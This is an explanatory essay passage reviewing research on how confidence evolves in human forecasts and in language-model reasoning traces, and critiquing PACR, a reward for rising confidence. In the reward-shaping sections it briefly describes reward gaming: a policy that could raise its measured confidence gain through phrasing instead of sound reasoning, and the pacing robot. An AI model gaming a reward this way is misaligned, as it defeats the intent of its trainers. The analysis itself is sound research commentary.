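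In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how people revised their forecasts, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgments or to make rare, large revisions.

Frequent updaters were more open-minded, looked at more information and improved over time. Forecasters who made small changes did better because their initial forecasts were more accurate. Someone who starts close to the right probability has less to correct, so small changes may result from accuracy rather than cause it. But the researchers also found that training in forecasting improved accuracy partly by making people's changes smaller.

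Small changes in a forecast don't show that confidence rose steadily, as it does in the everyday picture, because they can go in either direction. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% makes four changes of five points, and so does one who goes from 40% to 45%, back to 40%, and then to 45% and 40% again. Measures of the frequency and size of changes are the same for both.

An ideal forecaster who always moves in small, equal steps must change direction often. Suppose she starts at 50% and moves by five points at a time until she reaches 0% or 100%. Because of the martingale property, each step is as likely to be up as down, so she will need 100 steps on average, compared with ten if she only ever moved one way. She finishes ten steps from where she started, so on average 55 steps go towards the final answer and 45 away from it.

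Real questions don't always work like this. Many ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so each uneventful day justifies another small change in the same direction, as it did for the politician who avoided a gaffe. Frequent small changes could therefore come from a steady trend or from many reversals.

The full sequences of forecasts could distinguish between the two, but the published measures of frequency and size can't. In Augenblick and Rabin's analysis of forecasters from the same tournament, beliefs tended to move back towards 50% more than a Bayesian's would, so reversals were probably common. But that result describes forecasters in general, and the most accurate ones may have reversed direction less often or for better reasons than the others.

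## How confidence moves in the reasoning of language models

Researchers have to interrupt a person to find out how sure she is halfway through a problem, and the interruption may change how she thinks. With a language model, they can save the reasoning trace, restart the model from any point in it and ask for an answer as often as they like, without affecting the original trace.

### Reading confidence from unfinished reasoning

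To measure a confidence trajectory, a researcher lets the model write a complete trace, divides it into steps, and cuts it after the first one. The model then has to answer from that step alone. The researcher repeats this after the second step, the third, and so on, and the confidence readings, in order, make up the trajectory.

At each cut, the researcher can measure the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. Yoon and colleagues use the known correct answer, while *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) uses the answer that the model eventually gave. The researcher can instead let the model finish several times from the same cut, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see how much the answers agree. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses five such samples after each step.

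A probability read where the reasoning is cut off shows what the model would answer immediately. Zhao's samples could run to 150 tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates), so the model could reason a little further before answering. Agreement among the samples shows which answer the reasoning was heading toward.

Zhao summarised the five answers by their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

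H = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. Entropy is 0 if all five samples agree, 0.50 if four agree, and 1.61 if all five differ. Falling entropy means that the answers are converging.

Entropy doesn't track any particular answer. If four of the five sampled answers are 12 after one step and four of the five are 15 after the next, entropy is 0.50 both times. If 15 is correct, the probability of the true answer has risen sharply with no change in entropy.

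### Steady traces are right more often

Zhao tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 300 arithmetic word problems from a test called GSM8K. A trace counted as monotone if its entropy never rose from one step to the next, apart from a tiny tolerance. The 221 monotone traces were right 68.8% of the time and the other 79 were right 46.8% of the time. (The text of the paper gives 42 correct answers among the 79, but 46.8% of 79 is 37, and 42 is the number of wrong ones.)

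The fall in entropy from start to finish had almost no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of −0.06), and on average it was slightly larger in wrong traces than in right ones. Whether entropy ever rose along the way was a better guide to accuracy in this test than how far it fell overall. Zhao suggests that some traces converge quickly on a wrong answer. Easy questions may also contribute, because entropy can't fall if the samples agree from the beginning.

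Easy questions also complicate the main result. Flat entropy counts as monotone, so a trace whose five samples agree after every step passes the test even though its confidence never rose. Zhao tried to control for difficulty by having the model answer each problem three more times and comparing problems on which those answers agreed equally often. Monotone traces still had an advantage of 18 to 24 percentage points. But three answers give only a rough measure of difficulty, so some of the advantage could still come from easier problems.

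The size of the gap is uncertain. Zhao repeated the test with three other random seeds and found gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, an average of 9.1. On all 1,319 problems the gap was 11.5 points. The model got about 90% of the full set right but only 63% of the original 300. That difference is far too large to be chance, and Zhao does not explain it. A second small model from 2024, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, showed a gap of 34.7 points.

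The number of rises also mattered, as the table shows for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH-500 is a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Steps at which entropy rose | Accuracy on GSM8K (1,319 problems) | Accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| One | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Two | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| Three or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

Given these results, a rise in uncertainty is a useful warning sign but a poor reason to reject a trace. In the original test, 69 of the 221 monotone traces were wrong. On MATH-500, only 27% of traces were monotone, and the figures imply that rejecting every trace in which entropy rose at least once would have discarded about 56% of the model's correct answers.

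Whether a trace counts as monotone also depends on the number of samples taken at each step. With three samples per step, 84% of traces were monotone. With five samples, 74% were, and with ten, on a smaller set of 212 problems, 70% were. Entropy also has more chances to rise in traces with more steps. Of the traces with at most three steps, 81% were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more.

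### Wrong answers gain probability too

Welch and colleagues studied fairly small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers tracked the probability of its final answer as it reasoned about mathematical pictures. On average, this probability rose almost identically whether the final answer was right or wrong.

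Some rise in confidence is unavoidable when researchers trace a model's eventual answer back through its reasoning, as the urn example showed. It is more telling that confidence rose no more for correct answers than for wrong ones. This doesn't contradict Zhao's finding, because average confidence can rise equally for both even when wrong traces contain more dips.

The researchers' explanation is that the reasoning reveals the answer before the model states it. In one of their examples, the correct length is 2 inches, but the reasoning concludes that it is 3, which makes "3 inches" almost certain to come next. This high probability shows that the answer fits the preceding reasoning, but that fit is only weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

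To test this, they took 3,900 traces in which the model had mentioned its answer while reasoning about general-knowledge questions. They blanked out every mention and measured the answer's probability again. The correlation between this probability and correctness rose from 0.12 to 0.38, about what it had been without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.16. But on mathematical pictures, blanking out the answer hardly changed the correlation, perhaps because the blanked-out numbers were also part of the calculation.

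The next table compares two measures of confidence on the mathematical pictures: the probability of the model's answer, and how much ten separate attempts at the question agree.

| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single answers | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Correlation between the answer's probability and being right | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
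| Correlation between agreement and being right | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made the probability of its answer less informative. Agreement among the ten attempts became more informative, probably because each attempt had its own reasoning. By contrast, Zhao's five samples share the trace up to the cut, so they share any mistake in it. Accuracy on the 74% of problems that looked most reliable was slightly higher when Zhao chose them by agreement among three separate attempts (70.6%) than by monotone traces (68.8%).

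Welch and colleagues also had a model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability of its next answer was close to 100%. Repetition alone can therefore raise a model's confidence to near certainty.

### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied how long Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason. They gave the model 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked it to guess the confidence label, from "low" to "very high", that the experts had given each one.

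The model's guesses were 6% too high on average with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second task, guessing how sure experts were that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% with a limit of 768 tokens, and was back at 41.7% with the largest limit, 24,576.

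These figures are the model's estimates of the experts' confidence, and the model could have been very unsure of those estimates. So the experiment shows that some reasoning biased the model's judgments upwards, but not that the model became too sure of its own answers.

Letting the model search the internet raised its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked information, not time to reason. But the climate panel publishes the labels next to the statements, so some searches may have found the answer itself.

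Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, studied a model's confidence in its own answers. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with four instructions that ranged from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. They argue that a model can commit to an early hypothesis and then treat its own elaborations as support, much as a person may recall only reasons for the answer she already favours.

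Their data don't show overconfidence growing with the amount of reasoning. The model's average confidence was between 95% and 99% under every instruction, while its accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, so overconfidence fell from 49 points to 25. It did rise from 25 points with brief reasoning to 34 with step-by-step reasoning, because accuracy dropped.

Hiremath and Hiremath base their argument on a different measure, expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps. Gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, so this error can't be smaller than the overall gap. Yet the paper reports an error of 0.044 for direct answers, where the overall gap was 0.493, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different data. Also, only 574 of 1,368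 responses were usable. If the model was more likely to give an unusable response when it was unsure, the usable ones would make it look too confident.

### The Martingale Score

Confidence in the leading answer can rise on average even when reasoning is perfect, so researchers need another way to detect bias. He et al. used the martingale property to look for belief entrenchment, in which reasoning predictably pushes a belief further in the direction it already leaned. They tracked the probability of one fixed claim, such as "this event will happen", whichever way the model leaned at the time.

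Their Martingale Score comes from fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The score is the estimated slope, β₁. For a Bayesian, it is zero. With a score of 0.1, the average change is six points higher for a belief at 80% than for a belief at 20%. The scores for ordinary reasoning describe a single step, so the effect can build up over several steps. If beliefs at 50% don't change on average, a score of 0.1 would move a belief from 60% to about 76% in ten steps.

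The questions came from forecasting websites, r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions), and papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For the papers, the model had to predict acceptance or rejection from the reviews. These scores are for ordinary step-by-step reasoning without special instructions.

| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
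|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ reliably from zero. The models date from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek R1, the only one here built around long reasoning, was the least prone to entrenchment overall. When the researchers included other instructions, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Telling models to be critical of their existing opinions barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated each other, scores were near zero in forecasting, but in paper review they were higher than for ordinary reasoning in 13 of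 18 comparisons.

He et al. compared Martingale Scores with forecasting accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Combinations of model, instruction and method tended to forecast worse when their Martingale Scores were further from zero. For step-by-step reasoning, the fitted Brier score rose from slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero to above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

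This comparison is between combinations that each cover more than 100 questions, so it can't show which individual traces went wrong. The correlation doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors, although it remained after the researchers allowed for differences between models and instructions. They found no correlation in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are inconsistent.

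A score of zero doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. If every belief rose by five points regardless of its starting value, the slope would be zero even though the rise was predictable.

The way the researchers measured beliefs is a bigger concern. They had GPT-4o read each trace and give a probability for the claim after every step. It was supposed to consider only the steps so far, but it could see the whole trace. Suppose one trace really moves from 50% to 80% and another from 50% to 20%. If knowing the endings led GPT-4o to rate the starting points at 55% and 45%, respectively, the trace with the higher rated start would be the one that rose, and the score would be positive without any entrenchment.

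GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of two people (0.88 and 0.72) and of three other models (0.75 to 0.78). But the people did the same task, so they could have made the same mistake. Ratings from traces cut off after each step would show whether they did.

### Reversing an answer and repeating it

Entrenchment would prevent a model from abandoning a wrong answer. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for such reversals in Huginn-0125, a small model from 2025 that can reason without writing anything down. It repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers, and researchers can read its answer probabilities after each pass.

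The researchers gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions and 30 passes for each. When asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. The researchers counted a switch as a reversal if each answer had led for at least three passes in a row and the second became the final answer.

Reversals occurred in 32% of runs, and the new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. Cui and Ye report that runs with reversals were 34% more accurate than the rest. This is probably a relative difference, which would mean the other runs were right about 39% of the time. A difference of 34 percentage points would put them at only 18%, worse than guessing among four options.

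A rule against falling confidence in the leading answer would have prevented these corrections. But the comparison doesn't prove that reversing improved accuracy, because the runs with reversals may have involved different kinds of questions. The paper's breakdown of abandoned answers also includes only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often the model abandoned a right answer.

Larger models that reason in words seem to change their answers less often. For *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) collected over 9,000 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. The problems covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. They marked each sentence where a model reached an answer and could plausibly have stopped.

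Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. In those traces, the models stated that answer 4.7 to 8.6 times on average before stopping. When a model kept reasoning after stating an answer, the next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar at least half the time.

So a phrase that sounds like doubt usually doesn't lead to a different answer. Some of the repetition may be useful checking, since a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. The count also starts only when a model first states an answer, so it misses any errors the model corrected before then.

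### A confidence signal inside the model

Cheng and colleagues also studied why a model stops or carries on. After each stated answer, they added an unfinished sentence about confidence in that answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Higher ratings were only weakly correlated with stopping (0.15 across all stated answers and 0.22 within a trace).

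They then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for 100 answers with high ratings and for 100 with low ratings. Subtracting the low average from the high one gives a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to the activations while the model runs should make the model more confident.

Adding the confidence direction raised the ratings and lowered the probability of a word like "Wait" after an answer by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised this probability by 36 to 42 points. A direction calculated from the difference between stopping and carrying on changed the probability of such words about as much but barely affected the ratings. Continuously adding the confidence direction from the middle of a trace onwards made the models state their answer about four fewer times and write roughly 1,300 fewer tokens, with little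 change in accuracy.

The irrelevant numbers in Wang and Thompson's experiments changed only people's ratings, but the confidence direction changed both the model's ratings and how often it reconsidered. This is good evidence that an internal signal related to confidence helps determine when a model stops. It doesn't show that the signal is accurate, because raising it didn't require giving the model any reason to be more confident.

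### Adding up evidence

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, adapted the psychologists' experiments on evidence accumulation for seven recent but mostly small models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Each model received letters one at a time and then had to identify which of two letters had appeared more often. The best method is to keep a running difference between the two counts, like the lead of red balls over blue.

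When the models answered directly, they did about as well as guessing, and letters near the end influenced their answers far more than those in the middle. When the models could reason first, they did better and gave nearly equal weight to every letter. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down counts, which they then used in their final answers. The reasoning let them properly combine the evidence they already had, without adding any from outside.

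Xue and colleagues also had the models play ten games in one conversation without reasoning, and told them after each game whether they had been right. Over the games, the models became more confident, concentrating more of their probability on one choice, but they gave less probability to correct answers and relied even more on the latest letters.

The counting task also shows that confidence in the right answer can fall many times during flawless reasoning. In the standard version, one letter appeared 22 times and the other 18. If a model recounted them correctly, and its confidence at each cut depended only on the count so far, its confidence in the right answer would fall at 18 of the 40 letters.

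## Rewarding language models for rising confidence

The way a reward for rising confidence scores a trajectory affects how much it would discourage flawless reasoning of this kind. Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward (PACR) scores trajectories in two ways, which treat a fall in confidence very differently.

### How PACR scores a trace

Both versions start from the gain at each step, which is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

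Cₖ = ln p(correct answer after step k) − ln p(correct answer after step k − 1).

A gain of 0.69 means the step doubled the probability of the correct answer, and a gain of −0.69 means the step halved it.

The sparse version uses only the share of steps with a positive gain. If 15 of a trace's 20 steps raise the probability, the share is 0.75, however large or small the rises are. Yoon and colleagues combine it with the usual score of 1 or 0 for the final answer:

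reward = 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × share of rising steps.

The dense version scores each step separately. It adds the step's own gain to all the later gains, which count for less the later they come:

Gₖ = Cₖ + γCₖ₊₁ + γ²Cₖ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount of at most 1. Including later gains gives a step credit for progress it may have made possible.

The training method, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the reward for each of eight attempts at a question with the group's average and makes attempts below the average less probable. The sparse version replaces the usual reward in this comparison. The dense version keeps the comparison of correctness, with a weight of 0.9, and adds a bonus for each step. It calculates the bonus by rescaling the eight attempts' scores at the same step number so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 0.1. A fall in confidence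 can therefore reduce a step's bonus but can't make it negative.

In the sparse version, a correct answer gets a reward of at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so rising confidence can't make up for a wrong answer. Rising confidence matters most when all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, because the attempts then don't differ in correctness.

### A trace with a dip

Suppose the log-probability of the correct answer is −3 before a model starts reasoning, and −2, −4 and −0.1 after its three steps. These correspond to probabilities of about 5%, 14%, 2% and 90%. Perhaps the second step tries an approach that fails and the third finds one that works. The table compares this trace with one that ends at the same probability without a dip.

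| | Trace with a dip | Steady trace |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3, −2, −4, −0.1 | −3, −2, −1, −0.1 |
| Gain at each step | 1, −2, 3.9 | 1, 1, 0.9 |
| Sum of gains | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Share of rising steps (sparse) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Score of each step (dense, γ = 1) | 2.9, 1.9, 3.9 | 2.9, 1.9, 0.9 |
| Score of each step (dense, γ = 0.9) | 2.36, 1.51, 3.9 | 2.63, 1.81, 0.9 |

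The gains add up to 2.9 in both traces because the intermediate values cancel. For the same reason, a step's undiscounted dense score is the final log-probability minus the log-probability just before the step. The second step scores 1.9 in both traces, even though it lowers confidence in one and raises it in the other. The third step scores higher in the trace with the dip because it starts from a lower log-probability. With a discount, the dip reduces the second step's score, because the fall counts in full while the recovery comes a step later and is discounted.

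The sparse version penalises the dip directly. It also gives the maximum score to a trace of ten steps that each raise the log-probability by 0.01, although together they raise the probability only from 5.0% to 5.5%. If all eight attempts at a question were wrong, this trace would score higher than one in which the probability rose from 5% to 45% but fell once along the way.

Punctuation also affects the score, because PACR starts a new step at each line break or full stop. If the model wrote its second and third steps as one sentence, the dip would disappear and the trace would score 1.

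### Confidence gains in existing models

Before training anything, Yoon and colleagues looked for a link between rising confidence and good reasoning in several open models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They report three observations.

Confidence in the correct answer rose at a larger share of steps in traces that ended correctly than in traces that ended wrongly. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable, because in a correct trace the right answer is also the final answer, so its probability has to be high by the end. The urn reasoner shows the same pattern, even though her reasoning is flawless in every run. If she draws three balls from urn A and picks the urn that matches the majority colour, her probability for A rises on 78% of draws in the runs where she ends up right and on 27% in the runs where she ends up wrong.

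The second observation avoids this problem because it compares only correct traces. GPT-5 rated the logic of each trace from 0 to 5, and confidence rose more consistently in coherent traces than in those that reached the right answer through flawed or irrelevant steps. *Reasoning Within the Mind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in models that reason about images, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both papers compare the average share of steps at which confidence rises, so they don't show that a particular fall is a mistake. Irrelevant steps would also lower that share simply because they add no support for the answer.

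The third observation is that large gains tend to mark important steps. In one algebra problem, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, had a gain of 4.83, meaning that it multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 125. When Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of steps from correct traces and asked which was more critical, it picked the step with the larger gain more often than chance.

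However, GPT-5 was given the final answer and asked which step did more to increase the likelihood of reaching it, which is close to the definition of the gain. The result suggests that the measure works as intended, but not that it finds the steps that matter most in other ways. For example, a step that rules out a tempting mistake may matter a great deal but barely change the probability of the correct answer.

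### Training results

Yoon and colleagues trained three models on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on five other sets. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show how many points the dense version gained over training with the correctness reward alone.

| Model | Correctness reward only | Sparse PACR | Dense PACR | Dense gain on AIME 2024 | Average dense gain on the other four tests |
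|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 13.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

The dense version raised the average by 2.5 to 3.0 points. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, most of this came from AIME 2024, a competition test with only 30 problems, where their gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points amount to three and four more problems solved. The smaller model solved six problems before any training, four after training with the correctness reward, and seven with dense PACR, so differences of a few problems are weak evidence. Qwen3-4B's gain was spread more broadly across the tests, though more than half of it came from an 8.2-point rise in accuracy on OlympiadBench.

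The paper describes its results as averages over three training runs, but all nine AIME scores for the trained models correspond to a whole number of correct answers. This would be unlikely if each were an average of three different scores, so the AIME results may come from single runs.

The sparse version, which directly rewards consistent rises, added only 0.7 to 1.4 points. The version that lets a later recovery make up for a fall helped more.

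Yoon and colleagues also tried a harsher form of the dense reward, which subtracts the average score of the other attempts and so penalizes steps that score below it. Accuracy rose faster at first than with the ordinary dense reward, but it levelled off earlier and ended lower. They suggest that the penalties removed weak steps quickly but discouraged the model from exploring.

It is also unclear whether step rewards justify the extra computation they require. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored steps by letting the model finish the solution several times from different points and counting how often it succeeded. With this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 7.8 points less accurate after the same training time. Generating the extra solutions took most of that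 time.

PACR uses much less computing power because it needs only the probability of a short answer, so this result doesn't show that PACR is wasteful. But Singh and colleagues also tested a way of choosing better training problems, which improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Ordinary GRPO came within half a point of that method when they doubled the initial learning rate. Gains as small as PACR's could therefore depend on how carefully researchers tune each method, and Yoon and colleagues tried several weights for PACR's two terms.

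### A proof about a model that knows the answer

Yoon and colleagues also prove that confidence in the correct answer never falls on average under certain conditions. The proof concerns an "oracle", which is the same model with the correct answer Y already in view as it writes. If the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, the gain from a step h is

C = ln [p(h given Y) / p(h)],

where p(h) is the probability that the model would write the step without seeing the answer. The average of C over the oracle's steps is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so it can't be negative. This is the same upward drift that an onlooker who knows the truth expects in an ideal reasoner's log-odds.

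The result holds on average, but a single step can lower confidence, as drawing a blue ball did when urn A was the true one. Suppose the oracle writes step S 60% of the time and step T 40% of the time, while the ordinary model writes S 40% of the time and T 60%. The gains are the same as for red and blue balls, 0.405 for S and −0.405 for T. So 40% of the oracle's steps lower confidence in the right answer, even though the proof assumes they are all sound.

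For a model that has to search for the answer, the average gain is negative instead. The ordinary model writes T more often than S, so its average gain is 0.4 × 0.405 − 0.6 × 0.405 = −0.081. Under the proof's assumptions, the gain averaged over the model's own steps is always zero or negative, because the martingale property keeps the average probability constant and the average of its logarithm then can't rise. PACR trains on steps that the ordinary model writes, so the proof doesn't imply that its confidence should rise during training, even on average.

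Real models often do become more confident in the right answer as they reason, because reasoning makes them more accurate. But this means their measured confidence doesn't satisfy the proof's assumption. Suppose a model gives the correct answer an average probability of 20% if it has to answer immediately, and 70% if it can reason first. For Bayes' rule to apply, the first number would have to equal the average probability after reasoning, 70%. PACR measures the model's confidence by cutting off its reasoning and making it answer at once, so the measurement leaves out whatever the model would have worked out later. Measured gains can therefore be positive on average when reasoning helps, but the proof doesn't explain why.

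The proof also assumes that a capable model that can see the answer will write sound reasoning towards it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, either without the answer or with the answer and a request to reach it. They kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of the model on each set.

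The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on the MATH-500 test, about the same as the original model. The copy trained on solutions written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second scored 44.4%. The solutions used to train the second copy often stated the answer near the beginning and then justified it, and the second copy did the same on new problems, where it could only guess the answer.

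When the researchers showed the model the answer without asking it to work towards that answer, the loss on MATH-500 shrank to about one point, so seeing the answer did little harm by itself. A model that knows the answer can therefore write useful reasoning, but a correct conclusion doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is useful. PACR never trains on the oracle's steps, so this problem doesn't affect it directly. But it shares a weakness with Lee and colleagues' filter, because a trace that states the right answer in its first line will show a large, early rise in confidence even if it never derives that answer.

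### Reading is different from deliberating

The language research behind PACR's premise is a 2001 paper by John Hale and a 2008 paper by Roger Levy. Both are about how people understand sentences, not how they solve problems. They link the difficulty of reading a word to how improbable it is given the preceding words.

Even in reading, confidence in the correct interpretation can fall before it rises. The best-known example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and are confused when they reach "fell". Suppose a reader gives the correct interpretation a probability of 10% at "raced". The words "past the barn" fit better with a horse running on its own, so she lowers the probability to 5%. Then "fell" makes no sense if "raced" is the main verb, so she raises it to nearly 100%.

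Her confidence falls because she knows that English sentences that begin this way usually continue differently. Researchers call sentences like this one garden-path sentences, and Hale designed his theory partly to explain why people have trouble with them. So the theory that Yoon and colleagues cite to support a rising trend also predicts that the probability of the right interpretation can fall.

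A more basic difference between reading and deliberation is that a writer normally knows what she means. Her words therefore tend to guide readers towards the right interpretation, much as the oracle's steps tend to raise confidence in the right answer. Someone solving a problem has to choose each step without knowing where it should lead, and some steps will explore ideas that turn out to be wrong. We can learn little from studies of reading about how confidence should change during those steps.

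### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Researchers have long known that rewards for progress can go wrong. Suppose a robot earns a point for every step towards a door and loses nothing for a step away. It can earn more by walking back and forth than by going through the door. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward progress without creating this problem, called potential-based shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the method. A designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which estimates how promising it is, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

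F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ is 1, the rewards over an attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial one. A detour adds nothing to this total, because the robot only regains on the way back what it lost on the way out. If every attempt also ends with a potential of zero, the total depends only on the starting point, so the reward can help the robot learn faster without changing which behaviour is best.

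PACR's gains have this form if the potential is the log-probability of the correct answer and there is no discount, but the potential at the end isn't zero. In the earlier example, a trace that ends at −0.1 has gained 2.9, while one that ends at −4 has lost 1. Since all eight attempts at a question start from the same point, adding up the gains ranks them by their final log-probability. The total therefore rewards high final confidence in the correct answer, regardless of the path that led there.

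Researchers can reward that final value directly. Of the rewards tested in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), only the log-probability of the correct answer after the whole trace worked well both on mathematics problems and on questions with long answers that no program could check. Some of dense PACR's benefit might come from rewarding final confidence rather than the rise along the way. Yoon and colleagues compared PACR with a reward for correctness but not with a reward for final confidence alone, so their results can't separate these two effects.

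Several details of PACR also take it outside the guarantee. The standard formula multiplies only the new potential by γ, while PACR multiplies the whole gain, so it rewards an early rise in confidence more than a late one. The dense version rescales scores separately at each step number, and the sparse version isn't a difference in potentials. The theorem therefore can't rule out that PACR will lead a model astray, though this doesn't mean that it must.

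The potential also changes, because it comes from the model that PACR is training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) says the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the model. During training, the model could raise the measured gain by learning to solve problems better, or by learning to give the correct answer a higher probability after certain phrases.

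### Rewards for gathering information

Confidence gains are easier to interpret when each step brings in new evidence. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to play Twenty Questions, where a player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each reply, the researchers measured the change in the model's log-probability for the secret word. They rewarded rises and counted falls as zero, so that the model wouldn't lose credit for a temporary drop in confidence.

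A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 won 33.7% of games after this training, compared with 24.4% after training that rewarded only the game's outcome. The smaller version's success rate rose from 16.5% to 24.8%. Giving too much weight to the confidence reward made training worse.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for writing good search queries. It compared the log-probability of the correct answer after the model read the documents it found with the average after it read random documents from other questions. This tests whether the search helped, without requiring the model to be more confident than it was before searching. With Qwen2.5-3B, the reward raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 40.3% to 43.0%.

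One of their examples shows that a good step can lower confidence. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model searched for "Eiffel Tower completion year" and found a relevant document. The model already gave the correct answer, 1889, a high probability, but the document also mentioned that construction began in 1887. The log-probability of the correct answer was −0.42 after the relevant document and −0.18 after random ones, so the reward would have penalised a sensible query. Liang and colleagues avoid this by ignoring differences smaller than 0.5.

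Larger falls in confidence still count, but at a tenth of their size. When the researchers gave falls their full weight, the model learned to avoid searching, and accuracy dropped to 39.1%, lower than with no confidence reward. Ignoring large falls also worked less well than giving them a small weight. Together with PACR's test of harsher scoring, these results suggest that strong penalties for falling confidence can discourage useful exploration.

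A good step can also have a disappointing result. A doctor may order the most informative test available and get a misleading reading. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) therefore reward a question in Twenty Questions for the information it is expected to provide, averaged over the possible secret words and replies. Models learned better with this reward than with one based on the actual reply. The method requires a list of possible answers and an estimate of how likely each reply would be given each answer, which is practical in Twenty Questions but harder for an open-ended mathematics problem.

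### Confidence in the wrong answer

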